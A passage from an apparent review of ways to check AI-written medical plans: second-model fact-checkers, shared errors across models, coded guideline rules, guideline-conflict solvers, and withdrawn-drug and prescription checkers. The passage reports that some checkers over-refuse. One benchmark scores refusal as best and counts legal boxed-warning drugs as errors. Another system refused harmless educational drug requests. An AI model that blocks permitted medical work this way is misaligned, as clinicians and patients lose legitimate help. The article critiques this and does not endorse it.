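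The same arithmetic explains part of the gap between the cardiology and Munich results. About 14% of the statements in the Munich tumour-board answers were wrong, compared with an estimated 5% of the cardiology claims. If the cardiology claims had been wrong as often as the Munich statements, the cardiology checker's precision would have been about 74%, much closer to the 85% found in Munich.

Flat contradictions may be even rarer in everyday medical advice. *MEDFACT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 7,409 claims from a model's answers to Chinese patients' questions with web evidence. The evidence contradicted only about 1% of the claims and partially supported another 21%.

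### Models and people as fact-checkers

On that set of claims, people chose the right one of five labels 88.9% of the time. The best model tested, GPT-4o mini, was right 71.0% of the time. Labelling every claim "supported" would have scored 64% on the test questions, so the model did only slightly better than no checking. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the balanced score of both models the team tried it with.

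A separate benchmark, also named *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses harder texts. It tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct and half with a single error. Three medical professionals averaged an F1 of 0.752 at telling the two apart, and the best model reached 0.714. GPT-4o (0.674) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.666) scored about the same as flagging every text as wrong would (0.667).

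The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the team removed texts that all seven of its filtering models judged correctly. When the task was to locate the error, the gap nearly closed, with the professionals scoring 0.701 and XiaoYi, a Chinese medical model, scoring 0.686.

He and colleagues call the main problem "over-criticism". The published precision and recall imply that DeepSeek-R1 caught 91% of the texts with errors but also flagged about 75% of the correct ones. Having several copies of the model debate each text raised both figures, to 96% and 84%. The team suggests that an agent in a debate visibly contributes by proposing a new error but not by agreeing that a text is correct.

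Retrieval was the most useful addition. With it, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged fewer of the correct texts, about half, and its recall fell only to 87%. But the retrieved passages came from the same sources as the test texts. When they came from clinical guidelines and journals instead, DeepSeek-R1 improved much less, and it located 71% of the errors, compared with 76% without retrieval.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) also tested whether models can tell a faulty clinical note from a sound one. It used pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one version. The models saw one note at a time, without any reference text. A model got credit for a pair only if it flagged the faulty note and cleared the sound one, which random guessing would achieve in 25% of pairs.

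Thirteen of 15 open models did worse than that. Gemma 3-4B, for example, flagged 94% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7% of the sound ones. GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model in the study, got 42.3% of the pairs right in one English set. The models could often find the relevant sentence but couldn't judge whether it was correct. In the English pairs where they flagged both notes, they cited the sentence containing the error in the faulty note about 70% of the time.

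### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model adds protection only where it would not make the same mistake as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge often marked a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer.

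Different models also tend to make mistakes on the same medical questions. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) turned errors from simulated consultations into short questions and kept those that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong. In one consultation, an AI doctor told a patient taking ibuprofen that a proposed antidepressant had no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the gut. Of the 215 questions that medical experts validated, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 28% correctly, Grok 4.1 32% and Mistral Large 13%. None of these three models was used to select the questions. The questions may simply be hard for every model, but either way a clinic couldn't rely on a second model to catch these mistakes.

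The significance tests in *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* suggest that GPT-5.1 shares most of its errors with Claude Opus 4.5 and with Gemini 3 Pro, although the paper concludes that the models' error patterns diverge. Each model answered at least 96% of the 233 questions correctly. The published values fit only if Claude and Gemini each missed four of the five questions that GPT-5.1 missed. Chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one question.

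However, models that lack the same knowledge don't always give the same wrong answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, six older models all failed the same 16 questions from Chinese medical exams, but their wrong answers differed on 13 of them. A checker that reaches a different wrong answer could still flag the generator's claim, though it couldn't supply the right correction.

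Larger panels of models add less than their size suggests. If the judges' errors have an average correlation r, the number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

independent votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, so together they count as about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges counted as about 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

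A majority vote can do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a possible way to choose a better model to pair with the generator. They measured how similar the texts of 38 models were by compressing them in pairs, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. The least similar pairs had about half as much shared error beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Differences in the texts' meaning had almost no effect. They have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a panel more accurate,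 and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

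## Letting fixed rules carry out the guideline

A program with fixed rules isn't affected by errors in what a language model has learned about medicine, so it can catch mistakes that a second model would repeat. But it applies its rules as written to the facts it receives, so it can still be wrong if people mistranslate the guideline into code or a model misreads the patient's record.

### From guideline text to code

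A coded guideline consists of named conditions, a decision graph and sets of permitted options. The conditions are facts about the patient, each with a fixed set of allowed values, such as "has a gel failed: yes, no or unknown". The graph tests these conditions in a fixed order, and each path through it ends in a set of one or more permitted treatments.

For osteoarthritis of the knee, a programmer working from NICE's advice might write:

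1. Has an NSAID cream or gel failed, or is it unsuitable? If not, permit only a cream or gel.
2. If so, is the eGFR below 30? If it is, permit no NSAID tablets and refer the choice to a doctor.
3. Otherwise, permit an oral NSAID together with a stomach-protecting drug.

The 70-year-old's record lists no earlier treatment, so the program stops at the first step and permits only a cream or gel, which rules out the naproxen in her draft plan. But the code has a bug. Her eGFR is 28, and MIMS advises caution with all NSAIDs below 30, yet the program stops before its kidney check and so gives no warning about the gel. The programmer also had to make two choices that NICE's text doesn't settle, which were to turn "caution" into a ban on tablets and to assume that no gel had failed if the record didn't mention one.

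The idea of coding guidelines for computers is decades old. In Arden Syntax, an early language for medical rules, each module covers one decision and specifies when the rule is relevant, which conditions must hold and what to do. PROforma can describe care over time, using plans built from actions, requests for information, decisions and smaller plans. In *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006) used it to code a British guideline on high blood pressure for pharmacists, who would measure a patient's blood pressure and get advice such as "return in four weeks". Preparing the guideline for coding exposed ambiguities that needed clinical input to resolve. Patient data were another obstacle because Arden Syntax had no standard format for them. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care*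 describes this gap as well known.

Some systems use rules to choose the treatment before a model writes the plan, while others use rules to check the plan afterward.

### MedDEx: code chooses, the model writes

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, describe MedDEx, a system from October 2026 that works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the record and fills in fixed fields, such as the tumour's size and whether the patient has had surgery.
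2. Code works out the stage of the cancer from those fields and selects a treatment pathway.
3. The model writes the plan, using the patient's details and only the guideline text for that pathway.

If the pathway permits several options, the model picks one. No further step checks that the finished plan stays within the pathway.

For lung cancer, the code sorts patients into nine scenarios taken from American and Chinese guidelines. It uses the TNM stage, in which T describes the tumour's size and local spread, N the lymph nodes involved and M any distant spread. Some rules also depend on whether the tumour has a driver, a gene change that makes it grow and that a targeted drug may block. The code tries the rules in order and stops at the first one that fits.

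| Order | Scenario | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced, with driver, later treatment | Distant spread, a driver, and progression after earlier treatment |
| 2 | Advanced, with driver, first treatment | Distant spread and a driver |
| 3 | Few metastases | Distant spread limited to five lesions or fewer, first treatment |
| 4 | Advanced, no driver, later treatment | Distant spread and progression after earlier treatment |
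| 5 | Advanced, no driver, first treatment | Any other distant spread |
| 6 | After surgery | No distant spread, and surgery intended to cure is complete |
| 7 | Locally advanced, inoperable | No distant spread, N3 |
| 8 | Possibly operable | No distant spread, N2 or T3–T4 |
| 9 | Operable | Anyone else without distant spread |

Surgeons had already removed a 1.8 cm tumour from one patient in the study. One of two lymph nodes near the root of the lung contained cancer, and the tumour had a driver mutation called EGFR L858R. The model recorded these findings, and the code set T1b from the tumour's size, N1 from the affected node, and M0 because there was no distant spread. Rules 1 to 5 all require distant spread, so the first rule that fitted was rule 6. The model then received the guideline text on treatment after surgery and recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets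 this kind of mutation. The patient's clinician had chosen the same treatment.

A single wrong field can put such a patient in the wrong scenario. If the model had failed to record the surgery, the program would have gone past rules 6, 7 and 8 and stopped at rule 9, which is for patients who could still have an operation. Missing the cancerous node would not have changed the scenario, because rule 6 doesn't depend on nodes. An earlier system called LCAgent did miss this patient's cancerous node and still recommended osimertinib.

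### How much the code helps

The lung cancer tests used LungCURE, a collection of 1,000 real Chinese cases that Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) published in *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment*. Lu and colleagues gave the code and a language model the same extracted facts and the correct stage, so that they could test the choice of scenario alone. The table shows how often each picked the reference scenario.

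| Who chose the scenario | All cases | No distant spread | Distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| Model with the entry rules as well | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| The same, reasoning step by step | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| The same, with nine worked examples | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Code | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

Nearly all of the code's lead comes from patients with distant spread, where the order of the rules matters most. A patient with a driver and only three metastases fits both rule 2 and rule 3, and the program always stops at rule 2. For patients without distant spread, the code was only about four points ahead of a model given only the list. The model that reasoned step by step picked the right broad group of scenarios as often as the code did (94.2%), so its errors were mostly in choosing the right scenario within a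 group.

A keyword program derived the reference scenarios from the clinicians' written plans and the reference stage, so they aren't independent judgements of what the guideline requires. When the code's result differs from the reference, the cause could be a bad rule, a misread record, a keyword error or a clinician who departed from the guideline. The 79.9% therefore doesn't measure how often the code was right.

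Choosing the scenario more accurately also improved the plans much less than the table suggests. A language model scored the full system's plans, written with the correct stage supplied, at 65.5 out of 100 for agreement with the clinicians' plans. When the system's model, rather than code, chose the scenario, apparently from the bare list, the score fell by only 4.7 points. Giving the system's model the guideline text for all nine scenarios lowered the score by 15.7 points. Narrowing the text to one scenario seems to matter more than having code choose that scenario.

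### Bad facts in, bad pathway out

The code's accuracy depends on the facts it receives. When the smallest of the three models read English records and the system itself worked out the stage, the code picked the reference scenario in 67.0% of cases. Lu and colleagues then degraded the code's inputs without changing its rules. Letting the model work out the stage lowered the figure to 65.3%, and dropping the separate request for staging information lowered it to 54.5%. When the code received a free-text description of the patient and a stage predicted by the model, agreement fell to 24.7%, well below that of the best-prompted model in the table.

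Even the full system gets the exact stage right in only 18–32% of cases, depending on the model and the language. Many of the staging errors don't change the scenario, since mistaking T1b for T1c leaves a patient under the same rule. The system can therefore reach the correct pathway from a wrong description of the patient.

Lu and colleagues also compared MedDEx with systems in which language models make every decision. MedAgents has several "specialist" agents discuss the case. DermAgent, which Lu and colleagues adapted from a system for skin images, uses a planner, an executor and a critic that suggests corrections, a form of self-reflection. The scores below measure agreement with the clinicians' plans in English, with the correct stage supplied.

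| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 52.9 | 51.7 | 2.8 |
| Retrieved guideline passages | 49.9 | 44.0 | 38.4 |
| MedAgents | 51.4 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| DermAgent | 47.7 | 46.1 | 37.7 |
| LCAgent | 45.1 | 58.4 | 35.9 |
| MedDEx | 65.5 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

Discussion and criticism did slightly worse than one direct request with both Qwen models, although they helped Qwen2.5 in Chinese. They did far better with Llama, but only because the direct request had failed almost completely. LCAgent also selects the pathway by code, but the model determines T, N and M itself. With Qwen2.5, LCAgent did worse than a direct request, so using rules in only part of the system is evidently not enough.

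MedDEx was also cheap. It used roughly a quarter to a seventh as much text per lung cancer case as the multi-agent systems.

### Do larger models still need the rules?

All three models in the MedDEx study are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write the rules, but didn't test how well either could follow a guideline unaided. The best evidence on larger models comes from the benchmarks, and it predates both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

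Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, turned 2,274 guidelines into decision trees and had GPT-5.2 invent a patient for each path. The resulting benchmark, MEGA-CDP, has 42,353 patients. They tested 16 models, which were given the guideline and either got all the patient's facts at once or had to ask for them one question at a time.

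| Model | Right decision, facts supplied | Right decision, model must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 26.7% |

Even when given the guideline, these models got 24% to 39% of decisions wrong. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the MedDEx study, which suggests that results from small models may carry over to larger ones better than their size implies. The steep drop in the last column suggests that good decisions also depend heavily on having the right facts, as they did when Lu and colleagues degraded the inputs to their code.

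Chen and colleagues also scored how closely each model's steps followed the guideline's path. Two Qwen models with built-in reasoning made about as many correct decisions as their ordinary versions but followed the path less closely. The score penalises extra steps, so some of these deviations may be harmless.

On the same benchmark, MedDEx raised Qwen3-8B's score for the final decision from 83.2 to 96.3. Lu and colleagues used a graded scale, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The test favours code, because the rules came from the same decision trees that GPT-5.2 used to write the patient cases.

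Code brought almost no benefit on *MedGUIDE*, a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions built from 55 American cancer decision trees. MedDEx scored 69.7% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 68.8% for a single request. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the rules often leaving several permitted answers. Another possible reason is that the questions may give away their answers. In the sample question that Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) print, the model has to choose the appropriate consolidation therapy, but the case description already includes the team's plan to give arsenic trioxide, which is the correct answer.

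In MedGUIDE, a small model trained to pick the correct decision tree for each patient did so for 98% of them. This is encouraging for any system that has to find the right guideline, but the patient descriptions were written from the trees, which probably makes them much easier to match than real notes.

LungCURE's real records are harder. GPT-5.2 got the exact stage right in about 36% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25–28%, while the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, reached 59–61%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 96 cases. Rules can change the results of large models too. When Hao and colleagues added LCAgent to GPT-5.2, the share of its recommended drugs that matched the clinicians' choices rose from 36.0% to 56.6% in Chinese and from 31.3% to 42.1% in English.

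But with LCAgent, overall agreement with the clinicians' plans fell in 10 of 12 English comparisons in Hao and colleagues' table, although they report that it consistently improved performance. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's score dropped from 35.8 to 23.5. The paper doesn't explain how the drugs could match better while the plans as a whole matched worse.

### Rules that audit a finished plan

Rules can also check decisions after they have been made. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* describes an experiment that used coded guidelines to check care that patients had already received. Planner–Auditor, a January 2026 system, applies this idea to AI-written hospital discharge plans.

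GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drafts the plan as a list of actions, each with a type, details and a deadline. A short program then runs three checks:

- **Coverage:** does the plan include at least one action in each of four categories (follow-up appointments, medicines, patient education and symptom monitoring)?
- **Calibration:** does the model's stated confidence match how often its plans pass the coverage check?
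- **Drift:** has the mix of action types shifted across patients?

The program does not read the details of an action. A plan with naproxen and co-proxamol under "medicines" would pass if the other three categories each had an entry, because no rule checks the drugs against a guideline or a list of licensed products.

In the self-improvement set-up, the model can rewrite its draft before the program's final check. In replay, the system stores any plan that lacks a category despite a stated confidence of at least 0.8, and the model writes a new plan for that patient in a later run. The test used records from 50 hospital patients.

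| Set-up | Plans | All four categories present | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 50 | 32% | 0.544 | 0.564 |
| With stored context | 50 | 52% | 0.382 | 0.356 |
| With self-improvement | 50 | 86% | 0.126 | 0.062 |
| With both | 50 | 86% | 0.123 | 0.034 |
| Replay of failed cases | 7 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.107 |

Most of the gain came from adding missing education and monitoring, each of which appeared in only 54% of first drafts. This made the plans more complete, though a checklist in the original instructions might have achieved much of the same improvement. The replay result is based on seven plans.

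The calibration figures look more impressive than they are. The Brier score is:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 if the plan has all four categories and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the pass rate among plans with similar confidence. Lower is better for both measures. With self-improvement, the pass rate rose from 32% to 86%, while the model's average confidence barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.86. The pass rate therefore moved close to a confidence level that was already high with one draft. These figures don't suggest that the model got better at distinguishing its good plans from its bad ones, and they don't measure whether the advice was medically correct.

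A stricter auditor could use a decision graph like the one in MedDEx and flag any treatment in the finished plan that isn't among the permitted options. Neither study tested this.

### When two guidelines conflict

The 70-year-old with osteoarthritis also has kidney disease, and a guideline for one condition can recommend what a guideline for the other forbids. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, looked for such conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also treat heart failure and kidney disease.

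A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, turned each recommendation into a rule with a condition and an action. A solver, which is a program that tests logical statements, then compared the rules in pairs. It reports a "local conflict" when:

- one patient could meet both conditions;
- neither condition implies the other; and
- the actions are opposed.

For example, one rule recommends the drug for patients with diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function. Another forbids it for patients whose low blood pressure causes symptoms. Each rule makes sense alone, and they conflict only when a patient fits both descriptions.

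After a human expert corrected the rules, the solver found 2,442 local conflicts. In another 115 pairs, a rule for a subgroup conflicted with a broader rule, and in 37 pairs, two rules gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients. Local conflicts made up about 94% of the total (the paper's abstract gives 90.6%). Many of them may be easy for a doctor to resolve, because a contraindication normally overrides a recommendation.

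On a test set of 226 pairs of rules, the full system found 90% of the conflicts without human correction, and 83% of the conflicts it reported were real. GPT-5 found only 19% of the conflicts. Xie and Du built the test set from the system's own output, which experts then corrected, so it was less likely to include conflicts the system had missed. This biases the comparison in the system's favor, but 19% is still very low for a model that was given both rules.

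The solver detects conflicts but doesn't resolve them. Clinicians have to decide which rule takes priority, such as whether avoiding a dangerous fall in blood pressure matters more than protecting the kidneys in the long run. A programmer can then add their decision as another rule. Xie and Du leave automatic resolution to future work.

### Writing the rules and keeping them current

Translating a guideline into code also introduces errors. In Xie and Du's audit of 565 machine-written rules, 80.1% were exactly right. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" could become a rule for everyone because the sentence itself didn't mention diabetes. In a few rules, "should be considered" became "recommend".

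Lu and colleagues checked their machine-written rules against the source guidelines and with test examples, but no independent clinicians validated them. Such validation takes clinicians a lot of time. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours working out the guideline pathways of 121 lung cancer patients, or over an hour per patient.

The rules also need updating with each new edition of the guideline. A rule that permitted daily paracetamol for osteoarthritis would have stayed in force after NICE reversed its advice, until someone changed the code. Automation can do some of this work. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes an eight-stage process that converts an American cancer guideline into 1,586 structured test questions and can run again for each new edition. Five of the stages use a language model. If a similar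 process wrote treatment rules, a mistake that would distort a test score here would instead affect every patient who met the rule's condition.

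## Checking for withdrawn drugs and other legal limits

A rule can follow the current guideline and still permit a drug that has lost its licence, such as the co-proxamol in the draft plan for the 70-year-old with osteoarthritis. Even with the regulator's record, a checker must distinguish restricted drugs from banned ones.

### Withdrawn, restricted or off-label

Rofecoxib is a well-known example of a drug that suits the condition but is no longer sold. It is an NSAID designed to be gentler on the stomach than naproxen, and doctors used it widely for osteoarthritis. Its manufacturer withdrew it worldwide in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but text written before then still recommends it.

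Other official limits don't remove a drug from the market. A boxed warning is the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label, and doctors can still prescribe a drug that carries one. Clozapine, for example, has a boxed warning but remains the standard drug for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other treatment.

Off-label use means prescribing a drug for a condition outside its formal approval, which is lawful and common. The medical database used in *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) lists 2,568 off-label uses alongside 9,388 approved ones. A checker that flagged every off-label use would therefore raise many false alarms.

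A drug's legal status can also depend on the country, the form and the purpose. The painkiller metamizole is banned in the United States but common in Germany. Bromfenac is no longer sold as capsules but is still sold as eye drops. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it for nausea, yet the US regulator allows it, under tight controls, for a complication of leprosy. A drug that has lost its licence can sometimes still be prescribed, because British doctors can order an unlicensed medicine for a patient with a special need. A list of banned drugs that contained only names would get many of these cases wrong.

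### How "Trust but Verify" works

Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, built a checker for withdrawn drugs. One language model plays every role, with different instructions for each. After sorting medical questions from general chat, the system works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question and recommends a treatment.
2. It extracts the main drug and the condition from its answer, such as "rofecoxib" and "chronic osteoarthritis".
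3. The system searches the web for withdrawals, bans and safety alerts. The model reads the results and labels the drug safe or unsafe.
4. If the drug is unsafe, the model tries again with that drug excluded. It gets up to three retries, and refuses to recommend anything if it finds no safe option.

This design would need changes before it could check a whole plan. In the osteoarthritis draft, step 2 might extract only naproxen, in which case the system would never look up co-proxamol. The search also concentrates on US sources, but the patient is in England.

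The team tested five open models on 103 multiple-choice questions. The expected answer to each question is a drug that a regulator has withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning.

| Model | Error rate, no checker | Error rate, with checker | Chose the flagged drug, no checker | Chose the flagged drug, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99.0% | 37.9% | 97.1% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 38.8% | 92.2% | 31.1% |
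| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.2% | 40.8% | 76.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.3% | 35.9% | 79.6% | 28.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 99.0% | 35.9% | 84.5% | 26.2% |

The paper defines an error as recommending a withdrawn or banned drug. But its error rates are higher than the rates of choosing the flagged drug, so they apparently also count other definite answers. Osama and colleagues say the checker cut the error rate by about 53%, but that matches only the smallest fall in the table, for GPT-OSS-120B, and the average fall is 58 percentage points.

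They also report a safety score, which adds little. As applied, it deducts a quarter of a point for each error and gives zero for a refusal, so it is just the error rate on another scale. (The formula as printed would award a full point for choosing the flagged drug.)

### A test with no safe answers

One question asks for a selective COX-2 inhibitor, the group of NSAIDs that includes rofecoxib, for a patient with chronic osteoarthritis. The options are rofecoxib, a diabetes drug, a statin and an antibiotic. Refusal is scored as the best response to all 103 questions, including this one, so a program that refused everything would get an error rate of 0%.

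Because "safe" is never the expected answer to a question, the test can't show how often the checker blocks a good drug. *MDIA* (2026) suggests this risk is real. Its system checks drugs against the patient's condition before writing documents such as leaflets. When the developers extended the check to every kind of task, the system's score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50, because it refused harmless educational requests that mentioned drug names.

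The comparison also favours the checker, because only the models using it were allowed to say that no safe option existed. The models without it were told to explain why the correct option was correct and to finish with a letter. Some of the improvement may come from the permission to refuse alone, and Osama and colleagues didn't test a model that had this permission but no checker.

The test also includes drugs with boxed warnings, so at least 20 of the expected answers are drugs that US doctors can still prescribe. They include clozapine for treatment-resistant schizophrenia, argatroban for a dangerous clotting reaction to heparin, and thalidomide for the leprosy complication. Recommending these drugs is often appropriate, but the test counts it as an error.

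With the checker, each model still chose 27 to 35 flagged drugs. Some of those may be legal drugs that the checker correctly passed, in which case it catches withdrawn drugs better than the table suggests. But some of the refusals counted as successes may have blocked suitable treatment. Only results for individual questions could show how often either happened.

Osama and colleagues describe the process as "deterministic verification". The order of the steps is fixed, but a language model produces the verdict from search results, so the verdict can be wrong and can change between runs. Between 14% and 26% of calls to the system's various roles also failed to produce usable output.

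The team tested four commercial models with web search turned on, but in only a few chats. GPT-5.3 chose rofecoxib even though its answer included the fact that the drug had been withdrawn, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose oral bromfenac. GPT-5.3 seems to have treated the question as an exam in which one option had to be right. A doctor asking for a plan doesn't limit the model to a fixed set of options, so these chats are weak evidence about how often a plan would contain a withdrawn drug, but they do show that a model can have the right information and still not act on it.

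### Looking the drug up instead

A simpler checker would convert each drug name in the plan to a standard code, fetch the regulator's record for the right country and form, and flag any drug without a current licence. No model would need to judge search results. Osama and colleagues didn't compare their system with this kind of look-up.

The main difficulty is matching drug names. A foreign database may list paracetamol as acetaminophen, and co-proxamol only under its ingredients. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system, DrugClaw, that first matches different names for the same drug and then searches official sources, including US drug labels and the US list of approved drugs. They say that other systems with many search tools often skip the regulator's record and cite whichever page comes up first. DrugClaw cited primary sources more than any other system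 they tested, although the test questions came from databases it was built to search.

Looking up contraindications, the conditions in which patients must avoid a drug, is especially useful because general text often leaves them out. Rayeed and colleagues checked Wikipedia articles and research abstracts on 574 drugs. For a given drug, the odds that the text named a condition it treats were about twice the odds that it named a contraindication. Language models showed a similar gap. The largest of five Qwen2.5 models was 18.3 points more accurate than the smallest on what drugs treat, but only 5.0 points more accurate on contraindications. A second model trained on similar text would probably have the same gap.

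The models used contraindications well when given them in writing. Looking these questions up in official US drug labels raised accuracy by 15.8 points where the label stated the fact. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) includes a case study in which a system made two corrections to a patient's medicines. It made neither correction when the researchers removed the drug database records, so the corrections depended on the look-up rather than the model's memory.

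### Doses, interactions and contraindications

Hospitals already use rule-based programs that warn about risky prescriptions. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 68 trials in which such programs improved prescribing by 4.4%. But doctors override as many as 95% of the programs' alerts because so many are irrelevant.

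*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, an early system that combined a language model with fixed rules. Amazon Pharmacy used it for the narrower job of turning doctors' notes into clear directions, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A small language model extracts the dose, frequency and other parts, and the rules assemble them into a sentence. The program stops if a part conflicts with the drug database or if something essential, such as the frequency, is missing.

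MEDIC's main advantage was that it stopped on difficult cases. A rival model trained on 1.5 million directions made about 1.5 times as many errors overall because it kept writing confident directions for those cases. On the roughly 80% of prescriptions that MEDIC accepted, the rival made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC.

In live use, errors that pharmacists had to send back for correction fell by 33%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. MEDIC checks only whether the directions match what the doctor wrote. It can flag a technician's error in typing "daily" for a weekly dose of methotrexate, which can be fatal, but not the same error in the doctor's prescription.

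Judging the prescription itself is harder. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, gave five chatbots 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition in April 2026. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems. The table shows the share of these problems that each chatbot found, overall and for three important types.

| Chatbot | All problems | Dose and usage | Interactions | Contraindications |
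|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70.4% | 74.5% | 60.6% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 64.8% | 78.7% | 39.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.7% | 63.8% | 72.7% | 70.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 59.6% | 30.3% | 52.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 45.2% | 44.7% | 30.3% | 61.4% |

Even the best chatbot missed three in ten problems. The ChatGPT result comes from a small 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's newer models. The main results also don't count false alarms, so a chatbot that objected to everything could have scored highest.

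The best evidence for a plain look-up comes from a Shanghai hospital, where Liu, Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 213 real prescriptions (*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, 2026). For each drug, a program used the hospital's drug code to find the package insert and gave the text to the model. If it found no match, it referred the drug to a pharmacist. The share of prescriptions with hallucinations fell from 19.7% to 4.7%. Eight of the ten remaining hallucinations concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs.

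With the package inserts, the model flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions and 15 sound ones, a precision of 81%. Liu and colleagues estimate that precision would fall to 35% if only one prescription in 20 were faulty. Two junior pharmacists found 55% of the faulty prescriptions without the model's help and 98% with it.

Most of the faults were drugs that didn't match the diagnosis. Package inserts are legally binding in China, so some of these may have been off-label uses that would be acceptable elsewhere. The sample contained no confirmed contraindications or significant interactions, so these results don't cover those errors. The system had no access to kidney tests, so it couldn't have checked whether naproxen was safe for the 70-year-old.

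Ong and colleagues tested harder cases, with a median of 13 medication orders per patient and a total of 91 errors. Pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They found fewer of the dosing errors with the model's help (43%) than alone (52%). Retrieved documents didn't improve the model's own accuracy, which was 51% without them and 49% with them. A look-up by drug code may work better than a general search, but the two studies used different models and cases.

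A British study suggests how much a drug look-up could improve AI medication reviews. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-OSS-120B review the records of 277 patients without any reference text. It flagged all 206 patients who had a prescribing problem and correctly cleared 83% of the others. But it identified every problem and the right remedy, or correctly found nothing wrong, for only 46.9% of patients. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the clinician who judged the reviews saw the model's answers first.

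Only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual errors. A look-up could easily fix some of these, such as the claim that a brand of heart medicine contained clopidogrel, a drug that prevents clots. Most of the other failures came from misjudging the patient's situation or how care works in practice. One woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of the blood pressure drug ramipril. The model flagged this as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, but her doctor had intended a daily dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides.

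## Why agreement with a guideline is not the same as a good plan

A model can misjudge a patient and still write a plan that follows the guideline. Most studies score medical plans by guideline agreement, so they would count that plan as a success.

### Right by the guideline, wrong for the patient

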